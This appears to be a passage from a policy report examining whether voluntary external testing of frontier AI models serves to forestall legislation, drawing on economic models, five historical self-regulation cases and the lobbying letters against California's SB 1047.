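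Companies can sometimes forestall a law even when some of them free-ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical polluters, whose government will impose a tax unless they cut their combined emissions from 20 units to 16. If neither acts, each makes a profit of $64 after tax. If they share the cut, each makes $96. If one makes the whole cut, it makes $84 and the other makes $100. Each would prefer that the other make the cut, but a company that knows its rival will do nothing earns more by cutting than by accepting the tax, so the stable outcome is that one company makes the whole cut. By analogy, AI testing could be a response to the threat of law even if a few developers gave testers extensive access and others gave little.

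In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes worked best when every company joined, which suggests that such partial efforts may persuade few people. A 2017 version of the study reported a response only when nearly all companies joined. If the same were true of AI testing, a single developer that dropped out would raise the chance of a law from 30% back to 40%. That would add 10 to its expected costs from a law and save only 5 on testing, so it would have a reason to stay. But no developer would want to go first, so an industry in which nobody tested would be just as stable.

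Trade associations can help companies forestall a law by coordinating them. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies can forestall a law under a wider range of conditions when they coordinate than when each decides alone. They concluded that competition authorities should allow companies to coordinate voluntary pollution cuts. An association can set a common standard and track who has met it, but it cannot force outsiders to join. Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by smaller companies when trade associations were directly involved.

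For frontier AI, the obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that it could grow into a body like INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety organisation, but says it has "a very long way to go". The obstacles include antitrust law and the difficulty of building trust between competitors.

Even a successful joint effort may produce weak terms. In the model from *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000), the company with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If AI negotiations work the same way, an agreement among sixteen companies, such as the Seoul commitments, may commit them to little more outside testing than the most resistant company will accept.

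### What happens when pledges carry penalties

One way to hold rivals to a promise is to punish those who break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with an evolutionary game, a model in which players copy strategies that have done well.

Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster by a factor *s*. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the reckless developer loses everything it has gained. When the prize is large, two careful developers do better than two reckless ones if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers gradually become careful only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds,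 the race leads developers to be reckless even though both would be better off if they were careful.

In this model, speed is worth the risk when that risk is below 33%. Punishing all recklessness suppresses speed even then, if the punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Their alternative lets the two developers pledge to be safe before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that signs and then cheats is punished.

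The pledges worked well at every level of risk. When the risk was low, developers declined to sign and raced. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the promise and punish cheats. At high risk, developers took precautions without needing a pledge. In the middle range, developers who refused to sign could not take over by overtaking slower, safer rivals, because pledge-keepers took precautions only with a partner who had also signed and raced against everyone else.

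Compliance depends on the punishment for cheating, which slows the cheat's development. Either the other developer or an outside institution, such as the European Union, can impose it. A developer that punishes a rival may also slow itself down, and when it slowed itself as much as the cheat, some cheating persisted. The model also assumes that someone notices the breach.

Voluntary testing has had no punishment that strong. *Beyond Training* says AI self-regulation rests on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's reputation could serve as the punishment, but lost goodwill may not slow a company down much. The Illinois audit law comes closer to their model because the state can penalise a developer for breaking promises in its own safety framework.

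The paper also does not show that pledges forestall laws, because its model does not include a legislature. The model counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. Including harm to everyone else would lower the level of risk at which safety becomes the better choice, and so weaken the case for letting developers opt out.

A later experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt that rivals would stay careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's last move and on the state of the race. A developer would find a pledge hardest to keep when it was losing, which is also when outside testing would burden it most.

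### Where testing differs from cutting pollution

Unlike cutting emissions, which reduces harm directly, testing a model produces information that helps the public only if the developer acts on it or someone else can.

That information can also make a law more likely. In the earlier example, the law was worth 60, of which voluntary testing supplied 15. If the tests showed that a model can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, legislators might value the law at 80. It would then add 65 to what voluntary testing supplies, more than the 50 it costs to enact. Testing may also reduce that cost by making the practice easier to codify. If the cost fell to 40, the original law would pass again, since it would add 45.

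Developers have to allow for this risk when they decide whether to test. If joint testing has a one-in-five chance of uncovering something alarming and raising the probability of a law to 60%, and otherwise lowers it to 30% as before, the average probability is 36%. Each developer then saves 4 and spends 5, so testing is no longer worthwhile as a way to avoid the law. Developers can reduce this risk by controlling what testers publish, which gives them a political as well as a commercial reason to insist on approving the reports.

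The developer's calculation also assumes that the law would cost far more than voluntary testing. That is plausible for a law that imposes liability or lets a regulator block releases, but much less so for one that only requires the tests a developer already runs. If such a law would cost the developer an extra 10 in paperwork and lost flexibility, cutting its probability by ten points is worth only 1, which is less than the 5 that testing costs. Testing therefore makes more sense as a way to avoid costlier duties than as a way to avoid a testing mandate. A developer that already tests thoroughly for its own reasons might even gain from a mandate, because its rivals would have to bear the same costs and delays.

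## When industry self-regulation has headed off law, and when it has not

In the economists' models, companies that act early can prevent a law. It is harder to tell whether they did so in real cases, because most bills fail whatever the industry does, usually for several reasons. The five cases below all began with a threat of binding rules and a voluntary scheme, and enough time has passed to see what happened to both.

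### Video game ratings

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. On 3 February 1994 they and Senator Byron Dorgan introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, to create a federal ratings commission. According to ProPublica's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, the commission in the companion House bill would have worked with the industry on a voluntary standard and judged whether it gave buyers enough warning. The sponsors were therefore threatening to supervise a ratings standard that the industry could also set up itself.

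The industry did so. On 29 July 1994 the Interactive Digital Software Association, which represented the major game makers, presented a rating system to a Senate hearing. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reported that it won over two senators who had earlier threatened regulation, and Lieberman called the day "a turning point". The senators were more critical of a rival system for computer games, so they were not accepting whatever the industry offered. The Roanoke Times reported that industry officials expected 40% of the games sold that Christmas, and virtually all of those sold the next autumn, to carry ratings. Congress never passed the bill.

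Of the cases here, this one offers the best evidence that a voluntary scheme ended a particular bill. The sponsors had asked for ratings, and they said publicly that they were satisfied with the ones they got. But the House bill's last major action came on 24 May, two months before the July hearing, so the bill might have died anyway. A law might also have violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.

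The scheme lasted, and Patricia Vance, president of the board that issues the ratings, later said that virtually all games sold in the United States carried one and that most retailers refused to stock unrated games, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. But it did not end the threat of regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2000) held a hearing on media violence that covered both self-regulation and the constitutionality of government action, and GameSpot's *Views clash at Senate game hearing* describes a later one on laws restricting game sales. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, but the Supreme Court struck that law down in 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The scheme helped the industry in court as it had in Congress, since the majority observed that the industry's ratings already did much to keep such games from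 children.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that they might create new diseases. They called a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on principles for safe research. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Donald Fredrickson, reports that by spring 1976 the agreement was losing influence over scientists. In June 1976 Fredrickson, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of the work, issued safety guidelines.

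At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies chose to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, the most prominent of which was Senator Edward Kennedy's. Several borrowed from the voluntary guidelines. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper, describes a two-year measure to extend the guidelines' safety requirements to all public and private research. The guidelines had given legislators a draft to codify, but no bill passed.

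The guidelines probably made it easier for Congress not to pass a law, since most of the research already followed them. But scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, and during 1977 several of the people behind the guidelines concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger. In June of that year, 137 delegates to a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Congress was also split over federal preemption. The House bill would have overridden local rules, while Kennedy wanted to let local governments set stricter ones, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the lack of a law to such divisions.

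As another alternative to a statute, Fredrickson mentions that the health secretary, Joseph Califano, told agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. But Califano did so only when NIH released its revised guidelines in December 1978, after the bills had stalled, so his instruction cannot explain why they failed.

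The evidence that the guidelines stopped a law is therefore moderate at best. The guidelines were also only partly self-regulation, because NIH, a government agency, issued them and could stop funding anyone who ignored them. NIH relaxed the rules in January 1979 after experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* had caused no harm. The National Library of Medicine found that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

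### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress responded with a 1986 law on emergency planning and reporting toxic releases, and in 1990 it added requirements to prevent accidents, as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002) recounts. The American chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after the first law had passed, and the programme did not prevent the 1990 requirements.

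Some evidence about motive comes from the association's once-confidential documents, which Givel used to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation (cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*). The association also had a reputation to repair. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the programme.

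Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

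King and Lenox tested whether this was enough to change what companies did. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

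Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This gap was small, since companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a method that depends on the few companies that joined or left. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

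Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggested that the program might have turned public attention to those companies.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) objected that companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to cut pollution join to learn from others, a simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. They also considered some of King and Lenox's production data unreliable. To correct for self-selection, they predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants,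 an even less favourable result for the programme.

The programme does, however, seem to have reduced accidents, the kind of harm that led to its creation. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66.

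From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had long wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents either.

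Responsible Care faced a second political test after the attacks of September 2001, when Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill to make chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists. In *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*, the association's president told a Senate subcommittee that voluntary initiatives such as Responsible Care showed the industry's commitment to safety and security. Webber argued that companies were already taking many voluntary steps and that Corzine's bill was "not the right vehicle", as EHS Today's *Bush Administration Sits Out Debate On New Chemical Safety Rules* reported. His argument is an example of the use claim from another industry.

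The Senate committee that examined the argument rejected it and unanimously approved an amended bill in July 2002, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plant Security Act Approved in Senate Committee* (2002). In its report, the committee objected that the association represented only about 10% of the facilities with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, that nobody could enforce its measures and that no credible third party reviewed them. The bill would not have exempted plants from their legal duties for taking part in a voluntary programme.

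Yet the bill never became law. In March 2003, no federal law explicitly required chemical plants to guard against terrorism, according to *Homeland Security* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The heads of the EPA and the Department of Homeland Security considered voluntary efforts insufficient. Congress gave the department authority over plant security in autumn 2006, and the department's April 2007 rules let plants choose how to meet set standards, as GAO later recorded.

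The law was five years late, but the evidence that Responsible Care caused the delay is weak. More than two dozen trade associations had campaigned against Corzine's bill, which their members feared would make them replace hazardous chemicals or change their manufacturing processes. Their campaign is a more likely cause than a voluntary programme the committee had already dismissed.

The chemical industry later came to support regulation. The security programme lapsed on 28 July 2023 after the Senate failed to take up an extension that the House had passed by 409 votes to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The American Chemistry Council was among the groups that wanted the programme restored, 3E reported.

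### European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

European carmakers struck the most explicit bargain of the five. In 1998 their trade association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars would fall from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission accepted on the understanding that it would propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

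Governments collected the figures from new-car registrations, so anyone could follow progress. By 2004 the average was still about 163 grams. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the carmakers would miss the target and announced it would legislate. Regulation 443/2009 set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. The 1998 promise had bound the association as a whole, so a carmaker could leave the work to its rivals. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target and imposed penalties of up to €95 per car for each gram above it.

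The Commission said openly that it was holding back legislation in exchange for the promise, which is good evidence that the promise delayed a law. The length of the delay is less clear, because Germany and other countries with large car industries might well have blocked a regulation in 1998 anyway. Once the law was in place, average emissions in official tests fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the final deadline, though emissions on the road fell by much less.

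### Online advertising and privacy

In May 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Congress for an online privacy law. Two months later the main online advertising networks adopted a code, the Network Advertising Initiative, that let people opt out of targeted advertising. The FTC praised it, but a majority of commissioners still wanted a law, partly to cover companies that did not join. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. Membership of the initiative dwindled over the next few years, though the dot-com crash also closed several of the networks or led them to merge.

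The threat returned in December 2010, when FTC staff proposed a "Do Not Track" setting for web browsers, and members of Congress introduced several privacy bills in 2011. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which ran a newer self-regulatory scheme, promised at a White House event to honour such a setting. The 2011 bills lapsed when that Congress ended, although Senator Jay Rockefeller reintroduced his. In September 2013 the alliance withdrew from the talks on what the setting would require.

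This sequence seems to fit the forestalling hypothesis that companies promise more under threat and withdraw when the threat recedes. But the talks were already deadlocked, and Microsoft had angered advertisers by turning the setting on by default in its browser.

There is little evidence that self-regulation kept Congress from passing a privacy law. Broader bills stalled in 2022 and 2024 over whether to displace state laws and whether individuals could sue, not over the advertisers' code. California had already passed its own privacy law in 2018, after campaigners gathered enough signatures to put a stricter one to a public vote.

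### What separates the cases, and how far AI resembles them

A voluntary scheme can head off a law without reducing harm, or the reverse. Researchers have mostly studied what makes self-regulation reduce harm. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme may need explicit penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company is doing. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

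| Scheme | Source of the threat | Could outsiders check compliance? | Penalty for failing | Who took part | Would harm show quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ratings | Two senators with a bill | Yes, by looking at the box | Most shops refused unrated games | Nearly the whole industry | No, and its existence was disputed |
| NIH guidelines | Twelve bills and local governments | Partly | Loss of federal funding | Funded researchers and most companies | Yes, in an outbreak |
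| Responsible Care | Congress, after Bhopal and again after 2001 | Emissions yes, management codes no | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | About 180 companies with under a tenth of hazardous sites | Accidents yes, pollution slowly |
| Carmakers' promise | European Commission | Yes, from official data | None for a single company | About a dozen European companies, then Asian rivals | No |
| Online advertising | FTC and Congress, on and off | Only with technical tests | Publicity or referral to the FTC | Hundreds of companies | No |

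Every case involved a credible threat of legislation at some point, so the threat helps explain why the schemes began but not why their outcomes differed. The game makers were unusual in that the senators threatening them, Lieberman and Kohl, could also withdraw the threat. Once the two were satisfied, the bill lost its main supporters. Frontier developers, by contrast, face legislators in several American states, London and Brussels, and an access agreement that satisfies one sponsor does not stop the others.

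**Outsiders' ability to measure compliance** can work for or against an industry. Parents and senators could see a rating on a box, which helped the game makers' case. The carmakers' published figures showed that they were failing to comply, which gave the Commission grounds for a law. With AI, it is fairly easy to learn whether an outsider tested a model if the developer discloses it, but much harder to judge the quality of the test. Anyone who doubts a game's rating can play the game, but few people can repeat a test on an unreleased model, and OpenAI's contracts let it review what its testers publish.

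In the certification studies, outside certifiers made no measurable difference to chemical plants' average emissions or accidents. A compliance audit of AI developers, like the one Illinois will require, could have the same weakness.

Sanctions worked best when they came from outside the industry. Game publishers had to satisfy shops, and biologists had to satisfy the agency that funded them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's INPO, which twice passed its assessments to the government regulator. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the power to order one. Large customers could act as the shops did and refuse to buy untested models. But consumers get many AI products directly from the developer, and Google and Microsoft also own the cloud services through which businesses buy them.

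**A small number of companies** should make it easier to agree on a scheme and notice cheating. Frontier AI compares best with the chemical industry on this point, because the chemical industry's scheme left out more than nine-tenths of the hazardous sites. But ACEA had only about a dozen members and still missed its target. The nuclear operators behind INPO were also few, and regulation limited competition between them, according to King and Lenox. AI developers, by contrast, are racing each other, and newcomers or foreign companies can release capable models without joining any scheme.

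**How soon harm becomes visible** may explain why Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion is expensive and public the day it happens, while a plant's routine emissions can go unnoticed for years. Some AI failures would be obvious, such as a model deleting a customer's data. But if a criminal used a model to plan a cyberattack, investigators might never learn which model it was or whether better testing would have caught the weakness.

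A good safety record is weaker evidence of future safety for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. NIH could relax its rules because years of experiments with the same bacterium had gone well. Each new frontier model can do things earlier ones could not, so a year without a disaster gives less reason to expect the next release to be safe.

A visible disaster can also bring a law quickly. Congress legislated within two years of Bhopal, before the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme existed. After September 2001, when the industry could point to that programme, Congress took five years to act on chemical plant security. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Bhopal had killed thousands of people, whereas an attack on an American chemical plant was still only a possibility in 2001.

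## How opponents of California's SB 1047 used voluntary testing

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to require developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Trade associations, investors and several frontier developers campaigned against it until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Their letters went to the people who would decide whether the bill became law, so they are good evidence of whether opponents used voluntary testing to argue against it.

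### What the bill would have required

Legislators amended the bill in August. The version they sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by further training a covered model at high cost. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

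Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

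Starting in 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state attorney general. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders.

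The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, describes an earlier version of the bill. That version would have created a state division to accredit auditors and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The final text dropped the division and asked for "reasonable care", but it moved the audits up from 2028 to 2026.

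Neither version of SB 1047 required a developer to let an outsider test a model. The developer could have run every test itself, and an auditor would have checked its compliance, much as auditors will under the later Illinois law. The White House commitments had gone further by including external red-teaming. Voluntary external testing was therefore a poor substitute for the bill, since a company could have done such testing without meeting the bill's requirements, and vice versa.

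### What the letters cited

Opponents pointed to federal work on AI safety months before any developer had a testing agreement with US AISI. On 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote to state senators on behalf of a coalition of business groups that included the technology associations TechNet and CCIA. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) published a similar coalition letter in May.

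Opponents sent more letters as the bill neared its final votes and then reached Newsom's desk. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August and copied Newsom. CalChamber sent its *Floor Alert* to legislators on 23 August. SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Newsom for a veto on 30 August, and CalChamber (2024) asked for one on behalf of its coalition on 6 September.

| Letter | White House commitments | Guidance from NIST or US AISI | Companies' work with US AISI |
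|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, 26 March | Cited only to show that the bill went further | Asked legislators to wait for it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Cited twice, as part of federal action on AI | Named both bodies as sources of expertise, but cited no guidance | Not mentioned |
| CalChamber, 23 August | Cited once, as something many members had signed | Cited US AISI's draft guidance of July | Not mentioned |
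| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | Not mentioned | Said US AISI should develop standards | Cited as a sensible way to improve safety |
| CalChamber, 6 September | Cited once, as something many members had supported | Suggested it as the basis for a bill or order the next year | Not mentioned |

OpenAI relied heavily on the White House commitments in its letter to Wiener, saying they had reinforced its existing practices and given the industry a framework for formalizing its safety work. It also said it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as including the commitments. The two were separate. Companies made the commitments in July 2023, and Biden issued the order that October, as OpenAI correctly explains a page earlier in the letter. Companies do not sign executive orders, and the mistake makes the promises sound more like government policy.

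In March, CalChamber complained that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". The complaint was accurate about the bill's penalties, and in making it CalChamber conceded that the commitments did not already do what the bill would do. In its August alert, CalChamber instead cited the commitments to show that its members favoured a national approach.

Opponents who cited guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses US AISI, were mostly arguing for delay. In March, CalChamber asked legislators to let US AISI finish its work before they considered safety protocols tied to its standards. SIIA made the same request about NIST in a May letter. But the final bill told developers to consider guidance from both bodies, so California could have passed it first and let the guidance fill in the details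 later.

Some opponents cited a compulsory federal rule. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) pointed to the executive order's requirement that developers of certain powerful models report their red-team test results to the government. CalChamber had cited the same requirement in March. The claim that opponents used voluntary testing against the bill needs support from arguments that such testing makes both federal and state duties unnecessary, rather than arguments that a federal duty makes a state duty redundant.

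The federal duty was also at risk of repeal. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal Biden's order. Wiener cited that promise as a reason for California to act. CalChamber replied in its September letter that California could still legislate the following year, whoever won the election.

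SIIA and CTA came closest to using voluntary testing as an argument against the bill. They asked Newsom to veto it and presented voluntary cooperation with a government testing body as part of a better approach. "Leading AI firms are working closely with the AI Safety Institute", they told him, calling this a sensible way to make frontier models safer while the science of measuring them was still in its infancy. Yet they did not mention the testing agreements that US AISI had announced the day before, and "working closely" could also refer to drafting standards.

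OpenAI's omission is more surprising, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced three weeks before its letter that the company was arranging to give US AISI early access to its next major model. In the letter, OpenAI praised US AISI's expertise and endorsed a Senate bill to support it, but did not mention the arrangement. CalChamber also left the agreements out of its September letter, although they had been public for eight days. None of the four late letters named a model that outsiders had tested or a flaw they had found.

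Two other developers' letters, as quoted in the press, had a similar emphasis. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a June letter in which Meta objected that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the bill's safety tests and said that industry and governments were working together to decide which ones to use. Google warned in a passage quoted by The Markup that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Neither passage cited tests that outsiders had already carried out.

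No opponent in these letters argued that voluntary testing made all legislation unnecessary. OpenAI said it wanted federal regulation, and CalChamber said it would support a California executive order or bill the next year, perhaps building on US AISI's standards. Asking for a different or later law is consistent with forestalling regulation, which includes delaying it, but a company that sincerely preferred national rules could have written the same letter.

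The federal bills that OpenAI endorsed give some reason for scepticism. As OpenAI described them, one would give US AISI the backing of Congress, another would widen access to research resources and a third would train AI workers. None of these descriptions includes a duty on developers, whereas SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, carried penalties.

### The arguments that took up more space

CalChamber's two late letters each had one sentence on the White House commitments and far more on the developer's liability for what other people might do with its model. CalChamber argued that if a third party trained a model further on data about chemical or biological weapons, the original developer could be responsible for the result. It compared this to holding an engine's designer responsible for any dangerous product that someone else built around the engine.

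CalChamber overstated the point when it said developers would be liable for "any potential harm". The final text required reasonable care and concerned only critical harms, though the duty did extend to some versions of a model that other people had modified. This matters most to a company like Meta, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and cannot control what happens to them afterwards. Letting governments test its models would not have resolved this objection for Meta.

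OpenAI, which did not complain about liability, mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, rather than the states, because the models affect national security and competition with China. It said that federal agencies had the necessary expertise and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this warning a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based.

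Opponents also cited California Democrats in Congress. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. OpenAI quoted Lofgren, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the letter, and CalChamber twice quoted former Speaker Nancy Pelosi's description of the bill as well-intentioned but ill-informed. A Democratic governor probably gave these names more weight than a list of companies' promises.

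Other opponents denied that there was a problem to solve. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. This argument fits poorly with the one that cited voluntary tests for those same dangers, though the two came from different organisations.

SIIA and CTA said that SB 1047 asked developers for the impossible because nobody had reliable standards for measuring the risks of frontier models. Opponents could consistently make this argument and support voluntary testing, as long as they presented the testing as research. A developer can learn from an imperfect test without being penalised for what it misses, whereas a law attaches consequences to the result. But if the measurements are that poor, voluntary tests cannot offer much assurance either, and they give legislators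 little reason to believe that anyone has already established that the models are safe.

Voluntary testing was a minor supporting argument in the campaign against SB 1047. OpenAI and CalChamber mentioned the White House commitments in their letters, but their main arguments did not depend on them. SIIA and CTA relied only slightly more on voluntary testing, devoting two sentences to companies' work with US AISI and much more space to liability and the lack of standards.

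The letters also help test the prediction that developers will oppose laws requiring what they already do. None of the four late letters mentioned the annual audits, the part of the bill that would have given outsiders a permanent right to look inside the companies. This omission is hard to reconcile with the idea that opponents mainly wanted to avoid outside scrutiny, though they may have thought that attacking audits would sound bad.

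### The testing agreements of August 2024

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The next day, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memorandums with no legal force.

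Journalists immediately connected the agreements to the bill. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) mentioned the bill in its third paragraph, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also discussed the agreements in the context of the push for regulation. The Bloomberg story is timestamped 10:00 UTC, or 3 a.m. in Sacramento, so the news was out before the state Senate's final vote later that day. Senators still passed the bill by 29 votes to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. They had approved an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, but opponents had campaigned on many other grounds since then, so the agreements may not explain the drop in support.

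The Assembly vote cannot have prompted the agreements. At the start of August, about four weeks before the vote, Altman said that OpenAI had been working with US AISI on the arrangement, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The two sides would have had to settle who could handle an unreleased model, how to keep it secure and what the testers could publish, and such negotiations rarely take less than several weeks.

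The agreements may still have been connected to the bill, which had been public since February. OpenAI could have begun negotiating because of it, or hurried to finish before Newsom decided whether to sign it. OpenAI's behaviour before and after the threat of the bill can't be compared, because NIST formally established US AISI only in early 2024, at about the time Wiener introduced the bill, and no company could have signed an agreement with it before then.

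Pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators questioned Altman about reports on OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They asked whether the company would commit to making its next foundation model available to government agencies for testing before release, and requested an answer by 13 August. Altman announced the planned agreement less than two weeks after the letter. OpenAI's offer was much closer to the senators' request than to anything in SB 1047. But negotiations may have begun before the letter arrived.

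OpenAI was also becoming more active in federal politics. McKay, in *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model*, noted that the company endorsed the Senate bill supporting US AISI in the same week as Altman's announcement. It spent $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, up from $260,000 in all of 2023. McKay reported that the sequence had led some observers to wonder whether OpenAI was trying to influence federal policy. The increased spending does not show that the testing agreement was part of this political activity.

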